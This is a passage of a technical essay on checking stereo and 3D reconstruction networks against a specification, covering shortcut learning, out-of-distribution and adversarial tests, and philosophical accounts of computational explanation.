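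- Clustering: the system sorts the training shapes into 500 groups and averages each group. An image classifier picks a group, and the output is the group's average shape.
- Retrieval: a network maps the image to a point in a space where similar shapes lie close together, and the output is a training shape found there.
- Oracle: given the true shape, this procedure picks the most similar training shape. Nobody could use it in practice, but it indicates how well retrieval could possibly do.

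The score was intersection over union (IoU), which is the volume that the output and the true shape share divided by the volume that at least one of them fills. A cube shifted sideways by a tenth of its width has an IoU of 0.9/1.1, or 0.82, with the original.

Retrieval had the highest mean and median IoU of any usable system and did best in 30 of the 55 classes. Clustering beat AtlasNet and OGN, although it can output only 500 shapes, about nine per class. The oracle did much better than all of them, so the training set usually contained a shape very similar to the one in the test image. None of the usable systems was accurate. Half of the retrieval system's outputs scored below 0.43, which is the IoU between a cube and a copy of it shifted sideways by two-fifths of its width.

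These results show that a system can match the best networks of 2019 on this benchmark without reconstructing anything. They are weaker evidence about how the networks work. Tatarchenko and colleagues compared the distributions of scores class by class, and for most classes a statistical test found no significant difference between the networks and the recognition systems. But failing to find a difference does not establish that there is none, and two systems can have the same distribution of scores while failing on different objects. Comparing their errors object by object would be more informative. The evidence fits the paper's conclusion, that the networks primarily perform recognition, better than the claim in its abstract that they do "not actually perform reconstruction but image classification".

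A second experiment limits the result further. The standard orientation favours recognition, because a system that has identified a chair can place it in the grid without working out which way it faces in the image. Daeyun Shin, Charless Fowlkes and Derek Hoiem found in 2018 that networks generalise better to unfamiliar classes of object if they output the shape oriented as seen from the camera. Tatarchenko and colleagues repeated their comparison with shapes oriented this way. OGN and Matryoshka Networks lost a little accuracy, and retrieval lost more.

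For this version they also reported the F-score, which compares surfaces instead of volumes. Precision is the share of the output's surface that lies within a set distance of the true surface. Recall is the share of the true surface that lies within that distance of the output's surface. The F-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R). The table gives F-scores for five of the classes, with the distance set at 1 per cent of the grid's width.

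| Class | AtlasNet | OGN | Matryoshka | Retrieval | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Guitar | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Car | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Chair | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Cabinet | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

On chairs and cabinets, Matryoshka Networks scored higher than the oracle. A system that returned training shapes unchanged would be unlikely to do that, so at least this network was adjusting its output to the image. But it may not have used shading or perspective, because the oracle chose its shapes by IoU rather than F-score, and a network could also outscore it by blending stored shapes or rotating them to the right angle.

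Recognition is not always cheating, because no natural constraint determines the back of a chair photographed from the front, and the best guess comes from knowledge of other chairs. Shading, texture and perspective do carry information about the visible surface, so a score for the whole object combines accuracy on the visible side with guesses about the hidden side. A specification for this task would require accuracy on the visible side and treat the hidden side under its fallback clause. A benchmark built on it would score the two sides separately and keep near-copies of the training shapes out of the test set, a problem that Tatarchenko and colleagues identified but left for later work.

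### Mirrors, glass and blank walls

Suppose the stereo rig from the earlier examples faces a wall mirror 5 metres away. The glass has a disparity of 70 pixels. The reflection of a bookcase beside the cameras appears 10 metres away, with a disparity of 35 pixels. A matching system pairs the two images of the bookcase and reports 10 metres. A flat mirror produces the same images as an opening into another room, so the 10-metre answer satisfies the epipolar constraint, is consistent between the left and right images, and rebuilds the left image. The correct output under the relation clause is 5 metres, the distance to the first surface, but it fails the reprojection check.

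Stereo Anywhere, which combines stereo matching with single-image depth maps from Depth Anything v2, did well on painted holes, where the single-image map was wrong. On mirrors and glass, by contrast, stereo matching goes wrong and the single-image map is often right. Bartolomei and colleagues compared Stereo Anywhere with ten other stereo networks on Booster, a set of indoor scenes with many shiny and transparent surfaces, and on LayeredFlow, which has 400 image pairs with transparent objects. All the networks had learned stereo from the same synthetic image pairs, which contain no such surfaces.

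| Measure | Best of the ten other networks | Stereo Anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Booster, wrong by more than 2 pixels | 16.9% | 9.0% |
| Booster, end-point error | 3.6 pixels | 1.2 pixels |
| LayeredFlow, wrong by more than 5 pixels | 66.8% | 45.1% |
| LayeredFlow, end-point error | 18.2 pixels | 11.2 pixels |
| Middlebury 2014, hidden from one camera, wrong by more than 2 pixels | 26.3% | 20.3% |

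The improvement is large, but Stereo Anywhere is still far from reliable on glass. Bartolomei and colleagues tested it on LayeredFlow images at an eighth of their full width, and nearly half of the measured points had errors of more than 5 pixels, which corresponds to 40 pixels at full width.

Bartolomei and colleagues also tested the system as they added its parts one at a time. RAFT-Stereo, the matching network they started from, was wrong by more than 2 pixels on 17.8 per cent of pixels in Booster. Giving it the single-image maps without retraining reduced this to 15.9 per cent, but raised the error rate on Middlebury, a benchmark of ordinary indoor scenes, from 11.2 to 15.0 per cent. With retraining and fuller use of the maps, the rates fell to 11.3 per cent on Booster and 7.7 per cent on Middlebury. In a final step, they deliberately corrupted one source during training and added a hand-written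 rule for mirrors, which reduced the rates to 9.0 and 7.0 per cent. About three-quarters of the improvement on Booster came before that step.

The rule for mirrors applies where the single-image maps for the left and right views agree. If a coarser estimate of disparity is unreliable there, or puts the surface farther away, the system suppresses candidate matches that lie behind the single-image surface. In effect, the designers wrote an exception to the matching constraint into the program. This exception can fail at a real opening that looks like a mirror or a picture. If both single-image maps place a flat surface there, the rule will tend to suppress the correct matches. MonoTrap does not test this well, because a painted hole makes the single-image map overestimate depth, while this failure occurs when the map underestimates it.

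Bartolomei and colleagues emphasise that the stereo training images contained no mirrors or glass. But the system's single-image component, Depth Anything v2, had been trained on HyperSim, a synthetic dataset that includes such surfaces with their true depths. The system's success therefore doesn't show that a network can work out the depth of a mirror from general principles. Further training on Booster reduced the share of LayeredFlow points with errors above 5 pixels from 45.1 to 15.7 per cent. LayeredFlow is a separate dataset, so this drop suggests that the network learned something about transparent surfaces in general and did not just memorise Booster's rooms.

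Blank walls cause a different failure from mirrors because they supply almost no evidence of depth, whereas a mirror supplies strong evidence for the wrong depth. The main results for Stereo Anywhere do not report blank surfaces separately, although it was designed partly to handle them. The closest measurement is the last row of the table, which covers points that only one camera can see, so a correct depth there has to come from something other than matching. For a blank wall, the most likely source is the regularity that walls are flat. If the system can match the wall's edges, a plane through them gives the depth of the rest. That is a stronger assumption than smoothness, and it fails if the wall bulges.

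### Three explanations for an unexpected right answer

The same question arises outside vision. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, in which each planet moves under the sun's gravity alone. The transformer predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation (R² > 0.9999). They then trained it further to output the force on a planet, and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the sun's and the planet's masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. All five were wrong, and some did not include distance. The same search recovered the correct law every time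 when applied to a model given the true masses, positions and velocities. The transformer had therefore not learned Newton's law in a form it could transfer to a closely related task, but this test does not show what its accurate predictions were based on.

Such a model may use another true regularity. For planets, the obvious candidate is Kepler's law that each orbit is an ellipse with the sun at one focus. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on simulated elliptical orbits and varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, a probe could read the ellipse's dimensions from the network's internal activity with an R² of about 0.998, and the force with an R² of about 0.9. With two positions, the R² was about 0.9 for the ellipse and 0.999 for the force. The networks with longer histories also made more accurate long-range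 predictions. Liu and colleagues conclude that a long history leads the network to fit ellipses and a short one leads it to compute forces.

Their evidence for the force-based network is less independent than it looks. If r₀ and r₁ are two successive positions a short time Δt apart, the next position is approximately

r₂ = 2r₁ − r₀ + (Δt)²a,

where a is the acceleration, which for a planet of fixed mass is proportional to the force. A network that has only r₀ and r₁ and predicts r₂ accurately has therefore all but computed a, whatever it does internally. The high R² for force partly restates the network's accuracy. Liu and colleagues also had to choose in advance which quantities to look for.

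A sudden push to the planet would distinguish the two kinds of network better. If the planet is on a circular orbit, a push that raises its speed by 10 per cent lengthens its year by about 42 per cent. A network that works from forces needs only two positions after the push to predict the new path, but one that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions will make errors until all 100 come from the new orbit. Liu and colleagues speculate that force-based models handle unfamiliar situations better, but they did not run this kind of test.

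The model may instead have stored associations between inputs and answers, as the retrieval system does by design. Its accuracy should then depend on how closely a test case resembles a training case, and its mistakes should look like pieces of the training data, such as the wrong armrests on a correctly placed chair. A tester can check this by removing near neighbours of the test cases from the training set and retraining the model. If performance collapses while the constraint still holds, the original model relied heavily on stored associations. The distinction between storing examples and learning a general rule is not always sharp, because a model that smoothly blends enough stored examples can approximate such a rule.

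The specification may also assume more than the task needs. For example, the conditions for stereo require a surface to look equally bright from every direction, but matching only requires it to look the same from the two cameras. A network that gives correct outputs for satin paint may be matching in the ordinary way, in which case only the specification needs correcting. The orbit results are similar in that predicting the position of a single planet around a single sun requires only ellipses, while predicting the force requires Newton's law or something equivalent.

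A tester could use the mirror 5 metres from the stereo rig to tell the three explanations apart. Suppose a network correctly reports a disparity of 70 for the glass.

| Explanation | Change to the scene | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| It uses another regularity: the glass is flat and lies level with its frame. | Swing one side of the glass half a metre out of the frame, towards the cameras. | It reports about 70 at that side, where the true disparity is 78. |
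| It has stored what mirrors in similar rooms look like. | Keep the frame and the glass as they are, and change the style of the room. | Its error grows as the room becomes less like those in training. |
| The specification was too strict: dust and smudges on the glass are enough for matching. | Clean the glass. | Its answer moves towards 35, the disparity of the reflection. |

A network might combine all three, so the size of each effect matters more than whether it exists. The tester also has to make the changes one at a time.

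### What it takes to meet the specification

Suppose the tests show that a model is right for a reason other than the one in the specification. Whether it still meets the specification depends on whether the "why" is part of what one is checking. Philosophers have debated a closely related question about explanation. Egan (2017), in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, argues roughly as follows:

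1. A system has some capacity, such as seeing how far away things are, in its normal environment.
2. It has this capacity because it computes a certain mathematical function. One can define that function without mentioning vision or the environment.
3. Identifying the function explains something even if nobody knows the machinery. It predicts outputs for inputs that nobody has tried, and it sets a standard by which an output can count as a miscalculation.
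4. Facts about the environment are still needed to explain why computing that function there produces the capacity.
5. So the function characterises what the system does, and facts about the environment supplement it to explain the system's success.

Bechtel and Shagrir describe Egan as holding that the computational level mainly specifies the function. That summary is fair if "mainly" is not read as "only", because Egan writes that the computational level also refers to general facts about the environment. Her example is that Ullman's method for recovering structure from motion succeeds only because most objects are rigid.

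Shagrir ties the function to the world more closely. His argument, as Rumana, in *Explaining Mechanism-Task Fit in Neuroscience*, quotes and reconstructs it, has these steps:

1. The system's input and output states stand in some mathematical relation f.
2. Knowing f does not explain why the outputs represent, say, the edges of objects and not their colours.
3. The things in the world that those states represent also stand in the relation f.
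4. This match explains why computing f is appropriate for the task.
5. So a computational theory is incomplete without the match.

Egan herself says that the function alone does not explain success. The disagreement is over whether the function explains anything without the environment, and over the claim that the world contains the same relation as the system. Rumana objects that this claim confuses a task with one solution to it. Finding the zero-crossings of a smoothed second derivative is one way to detect edges, and later algorithms do it differently. Zero-crossings also match edges imperfectly, since they miss rounded edges and respond to glare. Rumana proposes instead that a mechanism is appropriate if its properties satisfy the constraints on doing the task better than chance.

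Models can be usefully compared with Egan's formula, in which a system achieves a capacity x by computing a function y in a context z. On the flat road, both networks achieve the same x, which is reporting the disparity of the surface ahead. For the network that matches, y is the shift that best aligns the two images, and z is a world of mostly smooth, matte, textured surfaces. For the network that relies on vertical position, y is (B/h) times the number of rows below the horizon, and z is level ground seen from a camera at height h. The two functions agree on flat roads but differ at the trailer, so on Egan's view the networks compute different functions, even if both have given the same results on every test so far.

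Shagrir's view does not rule out the network that uses vertical position. On level ground, that network's function also matches a relation in the world, though over a narrower range of scenes. Showing that a model meets a particular specification therefore requires showing the match that the specification describes, over the specification's whole domain, and not just some match.

By contrast, the matching network at the mirror computes the intended function and still outputs 10 metres for glass that is 5 metres away. On Egan's account it has not miscalculated, because the fault lies in the context. An engineer would therefore narrow the domain in which the network is used or improve its fallback, and would repair the network itself only if it had miscalculated.

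The retrieval system is harder for Shagrir's account because no process in the world resembles looking up a shape in a database. We can say at most that similar images tend to come from similar objects. Rumana's proposal handles the system, but perhaps too easily, because it only requires performance better than chance, which retrieval clearly achieves. A specification sets a higher standard through its tolerance and domain clauses.

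On both philosophers' accounts, two networks whose outputs matched on every possible pair of images would meet the specification equally well, however they worked inside. But nobody can test every pair, so a network's internal workings are useful evidence of what it would output for the untested ones.

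## Tests on data unlike the training data

Researchers can't test a network on every pair of images, so they usually look for weaknesses by testing it on a dataset it was not trained on. In an out-of-distribution test, the inputs differ systematically from the training data. For example, a network trained on computer-generated scenes might be tested on photographs. Error rates often rise sharply in such tests. Whether the rise counts against the network depends on how the inputs changed, and a specification lets testers decide which changes count before they look at the scores.

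### Which changes the specification covers

Some shifts leave every natural constraint true. Suppose the stereo rig from the earlier examples moves from a car to a lorry, which raises it from 1.5 to 2.5 metres above the road. A point on the road 10 metres away still has a disparity of 35 pixels, but it now appears 175 pixels below the horizon instead of 105. A network that matches points between the two images still outputs 10 metres, but one that learned the car's relation between disparity and height in the image outputs 6 metres. This error violates the specification if the domain clause includes cameras at that height.

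Other shifts break a constraint, such as the assumption that the scene is static. Suppose the two cameras fire 20 milliseconds apart while a car 10 metres away crosses the view at 10 metres per second. The car moves 20 centimetres between the exposures, or 14 pixels. Even a correct match then gives a disparity of 49 or 21 pixels, depending on the car's direction, and a depth of 7.1 or 16.7 metres. Firing the cameras together avoids this problem, but it affects any reconstruction method that assumes a static scene when objects move between photographs.

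| Shift | Effect on the conditions for stereo | Does a wrong disparity violate the accuracy requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| New objects, textures or visual style | None, if surfaces stay matte, smooth and detailed | Yes |
| New camera height, focal length or spacing, within the stated range | None | Yes |
| Thin fog | Contrast falls, but enough detail remains | Yes |
| Thick fog or darkness | Too little detail to match | No |
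| Wet road, glass or mirrors | The surface looks different to the two cameras | No |
| Moving objects photographed at different times | The point has moved between images | No |

Fog affects two cameras half a metre apart almost equally, so a wall in thin fog still looks the same in both images, but thicker fog gradually removes the detail that stereo matching needs. Rain is worse, because a drop on one lens is missing from the other and wet tarmac reflects the scene behind it.

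A network that outputs only a number where a constraint fails violates the specification's fallback clause, even if the number is correct.

### Shortcut learning and underspecification

Most of the terms for failures of this kind come from two papers published in 2020. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) coined the term "shortcut learning" in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. It had learned position instead of shape, and the training images didn't indicate which was intended.

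Geirhos and colleagues say that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut. But convolution does not prevent every shortcut, since MonoDepth is convolutional and still relied heavily on vertical position.

Geirhos and colleagues also set three conditions for a good out-of-distribution test: the data should clearly differ from the training data, the test should have a well-defined intended solution, and most current models should struggle with it. They consider the intended solution mostly impossible to formalise for complex problems, but a specification helps. For stereo, the relation clause states that solution. For example, two unrelated images of random noise have no correct disparity, whereas a random-dot stereogram does. The third condition is sensible for a benchmark that ranks models, but it is irrelevant to checking one model against a specification, because failing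 an easy test is at least as serious as failing a hard one.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that the training data may not determine which shortcut a network takes. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data, meaning data of the same kind kept back from training. Such models can behave very differently on other kinds of data.

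One experiment compared 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary images was little help in predicting its score on the pixelated ones. Underspecification, where training can produce different models that do equally well on ordinary tests, explains the spread between copies but not the fall in their average. In another experiment, two networks that detect eye disease were almost equally well calibrated on images from the four types of camera used in training, but their calibration differed markedly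 on images from a fifth type.

D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with structural failure, in which the wrong rule fits the training data better than the right one. Every copy of the network should then fail in much the same way, so retraining it several times helps to diagnose the failure.

A stereo network can get depth wrong even where matching works. Suppose a network measures disparity and the height of a road point in the image with independent errors of about one pixel each, and knows where the horizon is. Height then gives a depth three times as precise, so the most accurate weighted average gives it nine times the weight of disparity. For the underside of the trailer, which is above the road, matching correctly gives 10 metres and height gives 15, so the average is 14.5 metres. Retraining with a different random seed would not remove this error, because the weighted average is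 more accurate than matching alone on flat roads. Slopes and bumps reduce that advantage, so training on more varied roads would favour the weighted average less.

### Colour shortcuts in stereo networks

Chuah, Tennakoon and colleagues (*ITSA*, 2022) looked for shortcuts in three stereo networks trained only on Scene Flow, a synthetic dataset with about 35,000 training pairs. They suspected that the networks relied on two features of synthetic images: colours match very closely between the left and right views, and local colour in the left image helps to predict disparity. They altered the colours in Scene Flow's test images and measured the end-point error in pixels.

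| Change to the test images | PSMNet | GwcNet | CFNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Different random colour changes in each view | 13.98 | 3.13 | 1.34 |
| Left image turned grey | 37.68 | 8.41 | 1.32 |
| Right image turned grey | 9.82 | 2.25 | 1.09 |

CFNet's training included different colour changes in the two views, which probably explains why it still worked. The evidence for the first shortcut is ambiguous because all three alterations weaken the specification's assumption that a surface looks alike in both views, even though they leave most edges in place. The evidence for the second shortcut is stronger. Turning either image grey creates a similar mismatch, but PSMNet's error was almost four times as large when the left image was grey as when the right one was. Turning both images grey would be a cleaner test, since the two views would still match.

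The remedy, information-theoretic shortcut avoidance (ITSA), does not require anyone to name the shortcut in advance. It makes the features that a network extracts from each image less sensitive to small changes in the pixels:

1. The network extracts features z from an image x.
2. The training program calculates how strongly the features respond to each pixel and alters the image accordingly: x* = x + ε∇ₓz/‖∇ₓz‖, where ∇ₓz is the gradient of the features with respect to the pixels and ε, the size of the step, is 0.5.
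3. The network extracts features z* from the altered image.
4. Training minimises the usual disparity error plus (λ/2)(‖z_L − z_L*‖ + ‖z_R − z_R*‖), where L and R mark the left and right images and λ is 0.1.

The added term approximates the Fisher information, which here measures the average sensitivity of the features to the input. Minimising the Fisher information directly would need second derivatives, which take too much computation for large images. Chuah and colleagues also tried a standard method that compresses the features instead. On a digit-recognition task, compression raised accuracy on the original digits from 97.9 to 99.0 per cent, but lowered it from 40.9 to 21.8 per cent on digits with coloured backgrounds. With ITSA, accuracy on the digits with coloured backgrounds rose to 56.9 per cent.

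The next table gives the percentage of wrong pixels on real photographs, before and after adding ITSA. All the networks were trained only on Scene Flow.

| Network | KITTI 2015 (off by more than 3 pixels) | Middlebury, half resolution (more than 2) | ETH3D (more than 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | 29.3 → 5.8 | 29.1 → 12.7 | 16.1 → 9.8 |
| GwcNet | 12.8 → 5.4 | 18.1 → 11.4 | 9.0 → 7.1 |
| CFNet | 5.8 → 4.7 | 13.5 → 10.4 | 5.8 → 5.1 |

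These gains show that much of the original error was avoidable with the same synthetic scenes. Most of the improvement came from training on the altered images. For PSMNet on KITTI 2015, that training alone reduced the error rate from 29.3 to 8.6 per cent, and the added term reduced it further to 5.8 per cent.

ITSA reduces sensitivity to many kinds of small pixel changes, including camera noise, so the gains do not show that colour shortcuts caused the original failures. ITSA also would not remove every shortcut. Chuah and colleagues assume that shortcut features are highly sensitive to small changes in the input, but slightly altering the pixels of a road scene does not move a car up or down in the image, so a network that judges distance by vertical position could keep doing so.

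Chuah and colleagues also compared ITSA with the common practice of fine-tuning a network on KITTI, and tested both on driving images from other datasets. The fine-tuned networks did better on sunny and cloudy images, which resemble KITTI. At night, GwcNet was wrong on 25.3 per cent of pixels after fine-tuning and on 9.4 per cent with ITSA. They claim that ITSA also beats fine-tuning in rain and fog, which is true of PSMNet and GwcNet but not of CFNet, whose error rate in fog was 1.6 per cent after fine-tuning and 4.3 per cent with ITSA. They traced many of the remaining large errors to poor light, lens flare and reflections from wet ground, most of which break the conditions for matching.

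### Rankings that reverse on other datasets

A network's score on data like its training data can even be misleading about which of two designs is better. Zhong and colleagues, whose stereo network scores each candidate disparity separately, also built a version with 3D convolutions, which combine information from neighbouring disparities. They trained both on Scene Flow with the same settings.

| Test | 3D version | Proposed network |
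|---|---|---|
| Scene Flow, end-point error | 0.78 pixels | 1.09 pixels |
| Middlebury, wrong by more than 2 pixels | 33.7% | 33.1% |
| KITTI 2015, wrong by more than 2 pixels | 21.0% | 17.5% |

The 3D version performed clearly better on synthetic images but worse on both sets of photographs. Zhong and colleagues explain this by arguing that spatial patterns should not depend on disparity, and that 3D convolutions let a network learn links between the two that hold only in one dataset. They cite false boundaries that the 3D version drew on flat roads, which they attribute to "spurious associations from the training set".

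That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The Middlebury difference is 0.6 points on 15 images, and the table gives one score per network, with no spread across retrainings. Given D'Amour and colleagues' results, one would want results from several seeds before crediting so small a difference to the design. The KITTI difference is larger and harder to dismiss.

*Rethinking Monocular Depth Embedding for Generalized Stereo Matching* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reversal, in which Selective-IGEV beats the simpler RAFT-Stereo after fine-tuning on new scenes but does worse without it. Lin and colleagues suggest that closely linked branches in the network encourage shortcuts, though they do not test this directly. Their Middlebury error rates, for networks trained on Scene Flow, are 11.2 per cent for RAFT-Stereo and 11.8 for Selective-IGEV. *FoundationStereo* (Wen, Trepte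 and colleagues, 2025) gives 12.6 and 9.2 for the same two networks, which puts them in the opposite order. Wen and colleagues leave out points that only one camera can see, while Lin and colleagues include them, which may partly explain the disagreement.

### Training on a million scenes

The most successful response to these failures has been to train on far more varied data. Wen and colleagues rendered a million synthetic stereo pairs with randomised camera spacing, focal length, viewpoint, lighting and object arrangement. They trained their network, FoundationStereo, on these pairs and six existing datasets, then tested it on datasets from which it had seen no stereo pairs, which is called zero-shot testing. *TRUST-Stereo* (2026) describes a faster network trained on about 1.4 million synthetic pairs. Each paper also reports results for its network trained on Scene Flow alone, which makes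 the effect of the data fairly easy to see.

| Percentage of wrong pixels | Scene Flow only | Broad training |
|---|---|---|
| FoundationStereo, Middlebury | 5.5 | 1.1 |
| FoundationStereo, ETH3D | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| FoundationStereo, KITTI 2015 | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| *TRUST-Stereo*, Middlebury | 10.1 | 6.8 |
| *TRUST-Stereo*, ETH3D | 8.8 | 2.1 |
| *TRUST-Stereo*, KITTI 2015 | 5.8 | 3.5 |

Broad training therefore narrows the gap a great deal but has not closed it. On ETH3D's official test images, FoundationStereo was wrong by more than one pixel on 1.52 per cent of pixels without training on that dataset, and on 0.26 per cent after fine-tuning. Some of that difference may come from learning ETH3D's peculiarities, such as its grey images, rather than from better matching.

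Geirhos and colleagues warned that larger datasets do not make shortcuts disappear, and that "data cannot replace making assumptions". Wen and colleagues' million scenes are consistent with that warning, because choosing what to randomise means assuming what should not matter. If the camera's viewpoint varies from scene to scene, height in the image no longer reliably predicts disparity. Recording more hours from the same car would leave that correlation intact.

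Wen and colleagues also removed ambiguous scenes. They ran an early version of the network on its own training images, replaced every image pair in which the match was off by more than 2 pixels for over 60 per cent of pixels, and then repeated the process. The rejected pairs included extreme repetition, pervasive reflections and plain colours in bad light, where matching has no unique answer. This resembles enforcing a domain clause, but because they rejected pairs based on the network's errors, they could also have discarded scenes that are merely difficult.

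The test sets are more like the training data than the term "zero-shot" suggests. Both training mixtures include Virtual KITTI 2, a computer-generated imitation of some of KITTI's driving scenes. Wen and colleagues compared design choices by their error on Middlebury, so their Middlebury score is not fully independent. Even the version of FoundationStereo labelled "Scene Flow only" contains Depth Anything V2, which was trained on an enormous collection of real photographs. *WAVE-Stereo* (2026) notes that two other leading networks, MonSter and WAFT-Stereo, also depend on Depth Anything V2. Its own network has no such component and still performs well on several real datasets, so a single-image prior is useful but not necessary. None of this makes the gains illusory, since FoundationStereo improved most on Middlebury, an indoor dataset that Virtual KITTI 2 does not resemble.

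A single-image component also changes what a good score means. *PromptStereo* (2026) reports that its network did not do well on Booster, the set of shiny and transparent surfaces, when trained on Scene Flow alone, and that broader training cut the error to less than half that of the next-best method. As with Stereo Anywhere on glass, at least part of this gain must come from learned information about how windows and bottles usually look, so it isn't evidence that the network relies on the natural constraints. *Lite Any Stereo* (2025) trained a smaller network on a similar scale of data without relying on such a prior, and lists transparency and reflection among the network's remaining weaknesses.

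Lin and colleagues (July 2026) tested how much single-image depth can help when the stereo training data is narrow. They trained on Scene Flow, blended Depth Anything V2's depth map into each image, and used the map's gradients, the directions in which depth changes, to guide successive corrections of the disparity. Their method, which builds on RAFT-Stereo, reduced that model's share of pixels with disparity errors above 3 pixels from 9.9 to 6.8 per cent on sunny roads and from 13.6 to 9.3 per cent in fog, but only from 29.4 to 26.8 per cent in rain.

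Their breakdown by component shows that much of the benefit came from a third change, which ignores unreliable training labels near the edges of objects. On sunny roads, the two uses of single-image depth together reduced the error rate of their own baseline from 8.3 to 8.0 per cent, and the third change reduced it to 6.8. Single-image depth helped more in fog, where it reduced the rate from 12.7 to 10.8 per cent, and the third change reduced it to 9.3. This fits the view that single-image depth mainly helps where there is too little detail for matching.

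### When a shift changes many things at once

Moving from Scene Flow to KITTI replaces rendered surfaces with real ones, but it also changes the cameras, the image noise, the range of disparities, the kinds of object and how true depth is measured. A rise in error could come from any of these changes or several together. Comparing weather conditions has the same problem, because the rainy and sunny images come from different drives, with different traffic and light, and rain itself combines wet reflections with drops, spray and low contrast. We therefore can't tell from an error rate of 27 per cent in rain how many of the wrong pixels lay where the images still determined the answer.

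D'Amour and colleagues distinguish such tests, which compare averages over two datasets, from contrastive evaluations, which alter one input and check how the output changes. A simulator could render the same road dry and then wet, with everything else unchanged. Testers could then mark which pixels still satisfy the conditions for stereo and score only those. Retraining the network with several seeds would show whether the failure is a stable effect of the training data or an accident of one run. (One can also search for the alteration that harms a particular model most, which finds weaknesses but says little about how common they are.)

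Success is just as hard to interpret, because a shortcut keeps working as long as the shift preserves the correlation it relies on. Sun, fog and rain all leave the camera at the same height above a mostly flat road. A network that judged distance by height in the image could be equally accurate in all three, provided it could still see where objects met the ground. The same network could then misjudge distances along the road by 40 per cent if the camera were mounted higher, on a lorry.

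## Adversarial tests

An adversarial test starts from an image that the network handles well and searches for a nearby one that it gets wrong. The search can find violations of a specification that thousands of randomly chosen images would miss, whereas testing on another dataset exposes a weakness only by chance. If the search finds no violations, a better search still might.

### Why random noise misses these failures

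An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model's output as wrong as possible. The tester sets a bound ε on how far any pixel value may move, then looks for changes v₁ to vₙ within that bound that increase the network's error the most. For very small changes, the error measure rises by about

g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + … + gₙvₙ,

where the gradient gᵢ is the rate at which the error rises with pixel value i. The fast gradient sign method raises a value by ε if its gradient is positive and lowers it by ε if its gradient is negative, so every term adds to the error. If the gradients all have a similar size g, the total is nεg. With random signs most of the terms cancel, and the total is typically about √n · εg.

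A pair of 256-by-640-pixel colour images contains 983,040 values, the square root of which is about 990. A random change would therefore have roughly a thousandth of the effect of an adversarial change of the same size. This estimate holds only very close to the original images, so stronger attacks take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each.

### Wrong answers where the images fix the depth

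A single photograph does not determine depth, so it is unsurprising that a small change can push a single-image network from one interpretation to another. Stereo is different, as Wong and colleagues point out, because the two images determine the depth where the conditions for matching hold. If a network outputs a different depth there, its output contradicts the evidence in the images.

The tests covered three stereo networks and 40 image pairs from KITTI. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the largest limit on how much any pixel could change was 0.02, which is about 5 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The smallest limit was 0.002, or about half a step. The table gives the percentage of wrong pixels.

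| Change to the images | AANet | DeepPruner | PSMNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 1.15 | 3.27 |
| Random noise, up to 0.02 | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |
| One-step perturbation, 0.002 | 4.18 | 5.93 | 38.11 |
| One-step perturbation, 0.02 | 42.09 | 59.86 | 97.33 |
| 40-step perturbation, 0.02 | About 87 | 100 | 100 |

The errors are substantial. Wong and colleagues shrank the images to about half their width, so the three-pixel threshold corresponds to nearly six pixels at full size. Changing only the left image raised PSMNet's one-step error to 96.98 per cent.

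The comparison with random noise makes the networks look slightly worse than it should, because the one-step method changes almost every value by the full 0.02 and the noise changes most values by less. But the 40-step perturbation of PSMNet changed the pixels by only about 37 per cent as much, on average, as the one-step perturbation. That is less than the average change from uniform noise, so the pattern of the changes matters far more than their size.

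Wong and colleagues support their claim about the well-determined region with example images rather than a separate score. In these images, the smallest perturbations mostly damage the sky and plain surfaces, while the 40-step ones also damage textured areas. The error rates also give some support. If a share w of the scored pixels is well determined and a share e is wrong, then at least a share e + w − 1 is both. Suppose, for illustration, that w is one half. The one-step attack at 0.02 must then have corrupted at least 95 per cent of PSMNet's well-determined pixels and 20 per cent of DeepPruner's, but possibly none of AANet's. The 40-step attack must have corrupted at least 74 per cent of AANet's. At 0.002, all the damage to all three networks could lie outside the well-determined region.

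One can also check whether the altered images still contain the answer. Imagine a simple program that compares small patches by their average difference in brightness. In an ideal pair, the two patches at the correct match are identical. A perturbation can change each image by ε, so afterwards they differ by at most 2ε. A wrong match that originally differed by c still differs by at least c − 2ε. The correct match therefore wins wherever

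c > 4ε,

which is 0.08 at the largest bound. Lane markings and window frames often differ from their surroundings by much more than that, at least in good light. The evidence is still in the images there, and simple arithmetic can recover it. (Real pairs also contain some noise, so the margin has to be a little larger.)

Wong and colleagues' results do not quite establish their claim that the network is "forced to ignore the evidence". A network might compare the two images as it should but use learned features that a small perturbation can disrupt. The outlines of cars and people often remained visible in the corrupted disparity maps, which suggests that the networks were still responding to the images. The output violates the specification either way, but this does not show that the network relied on a shortcut. The perturbations leave a car's height in the image unchanged, so a network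 that relied on height might withstand them better than one that matched points.

### Explicit matching and retraining

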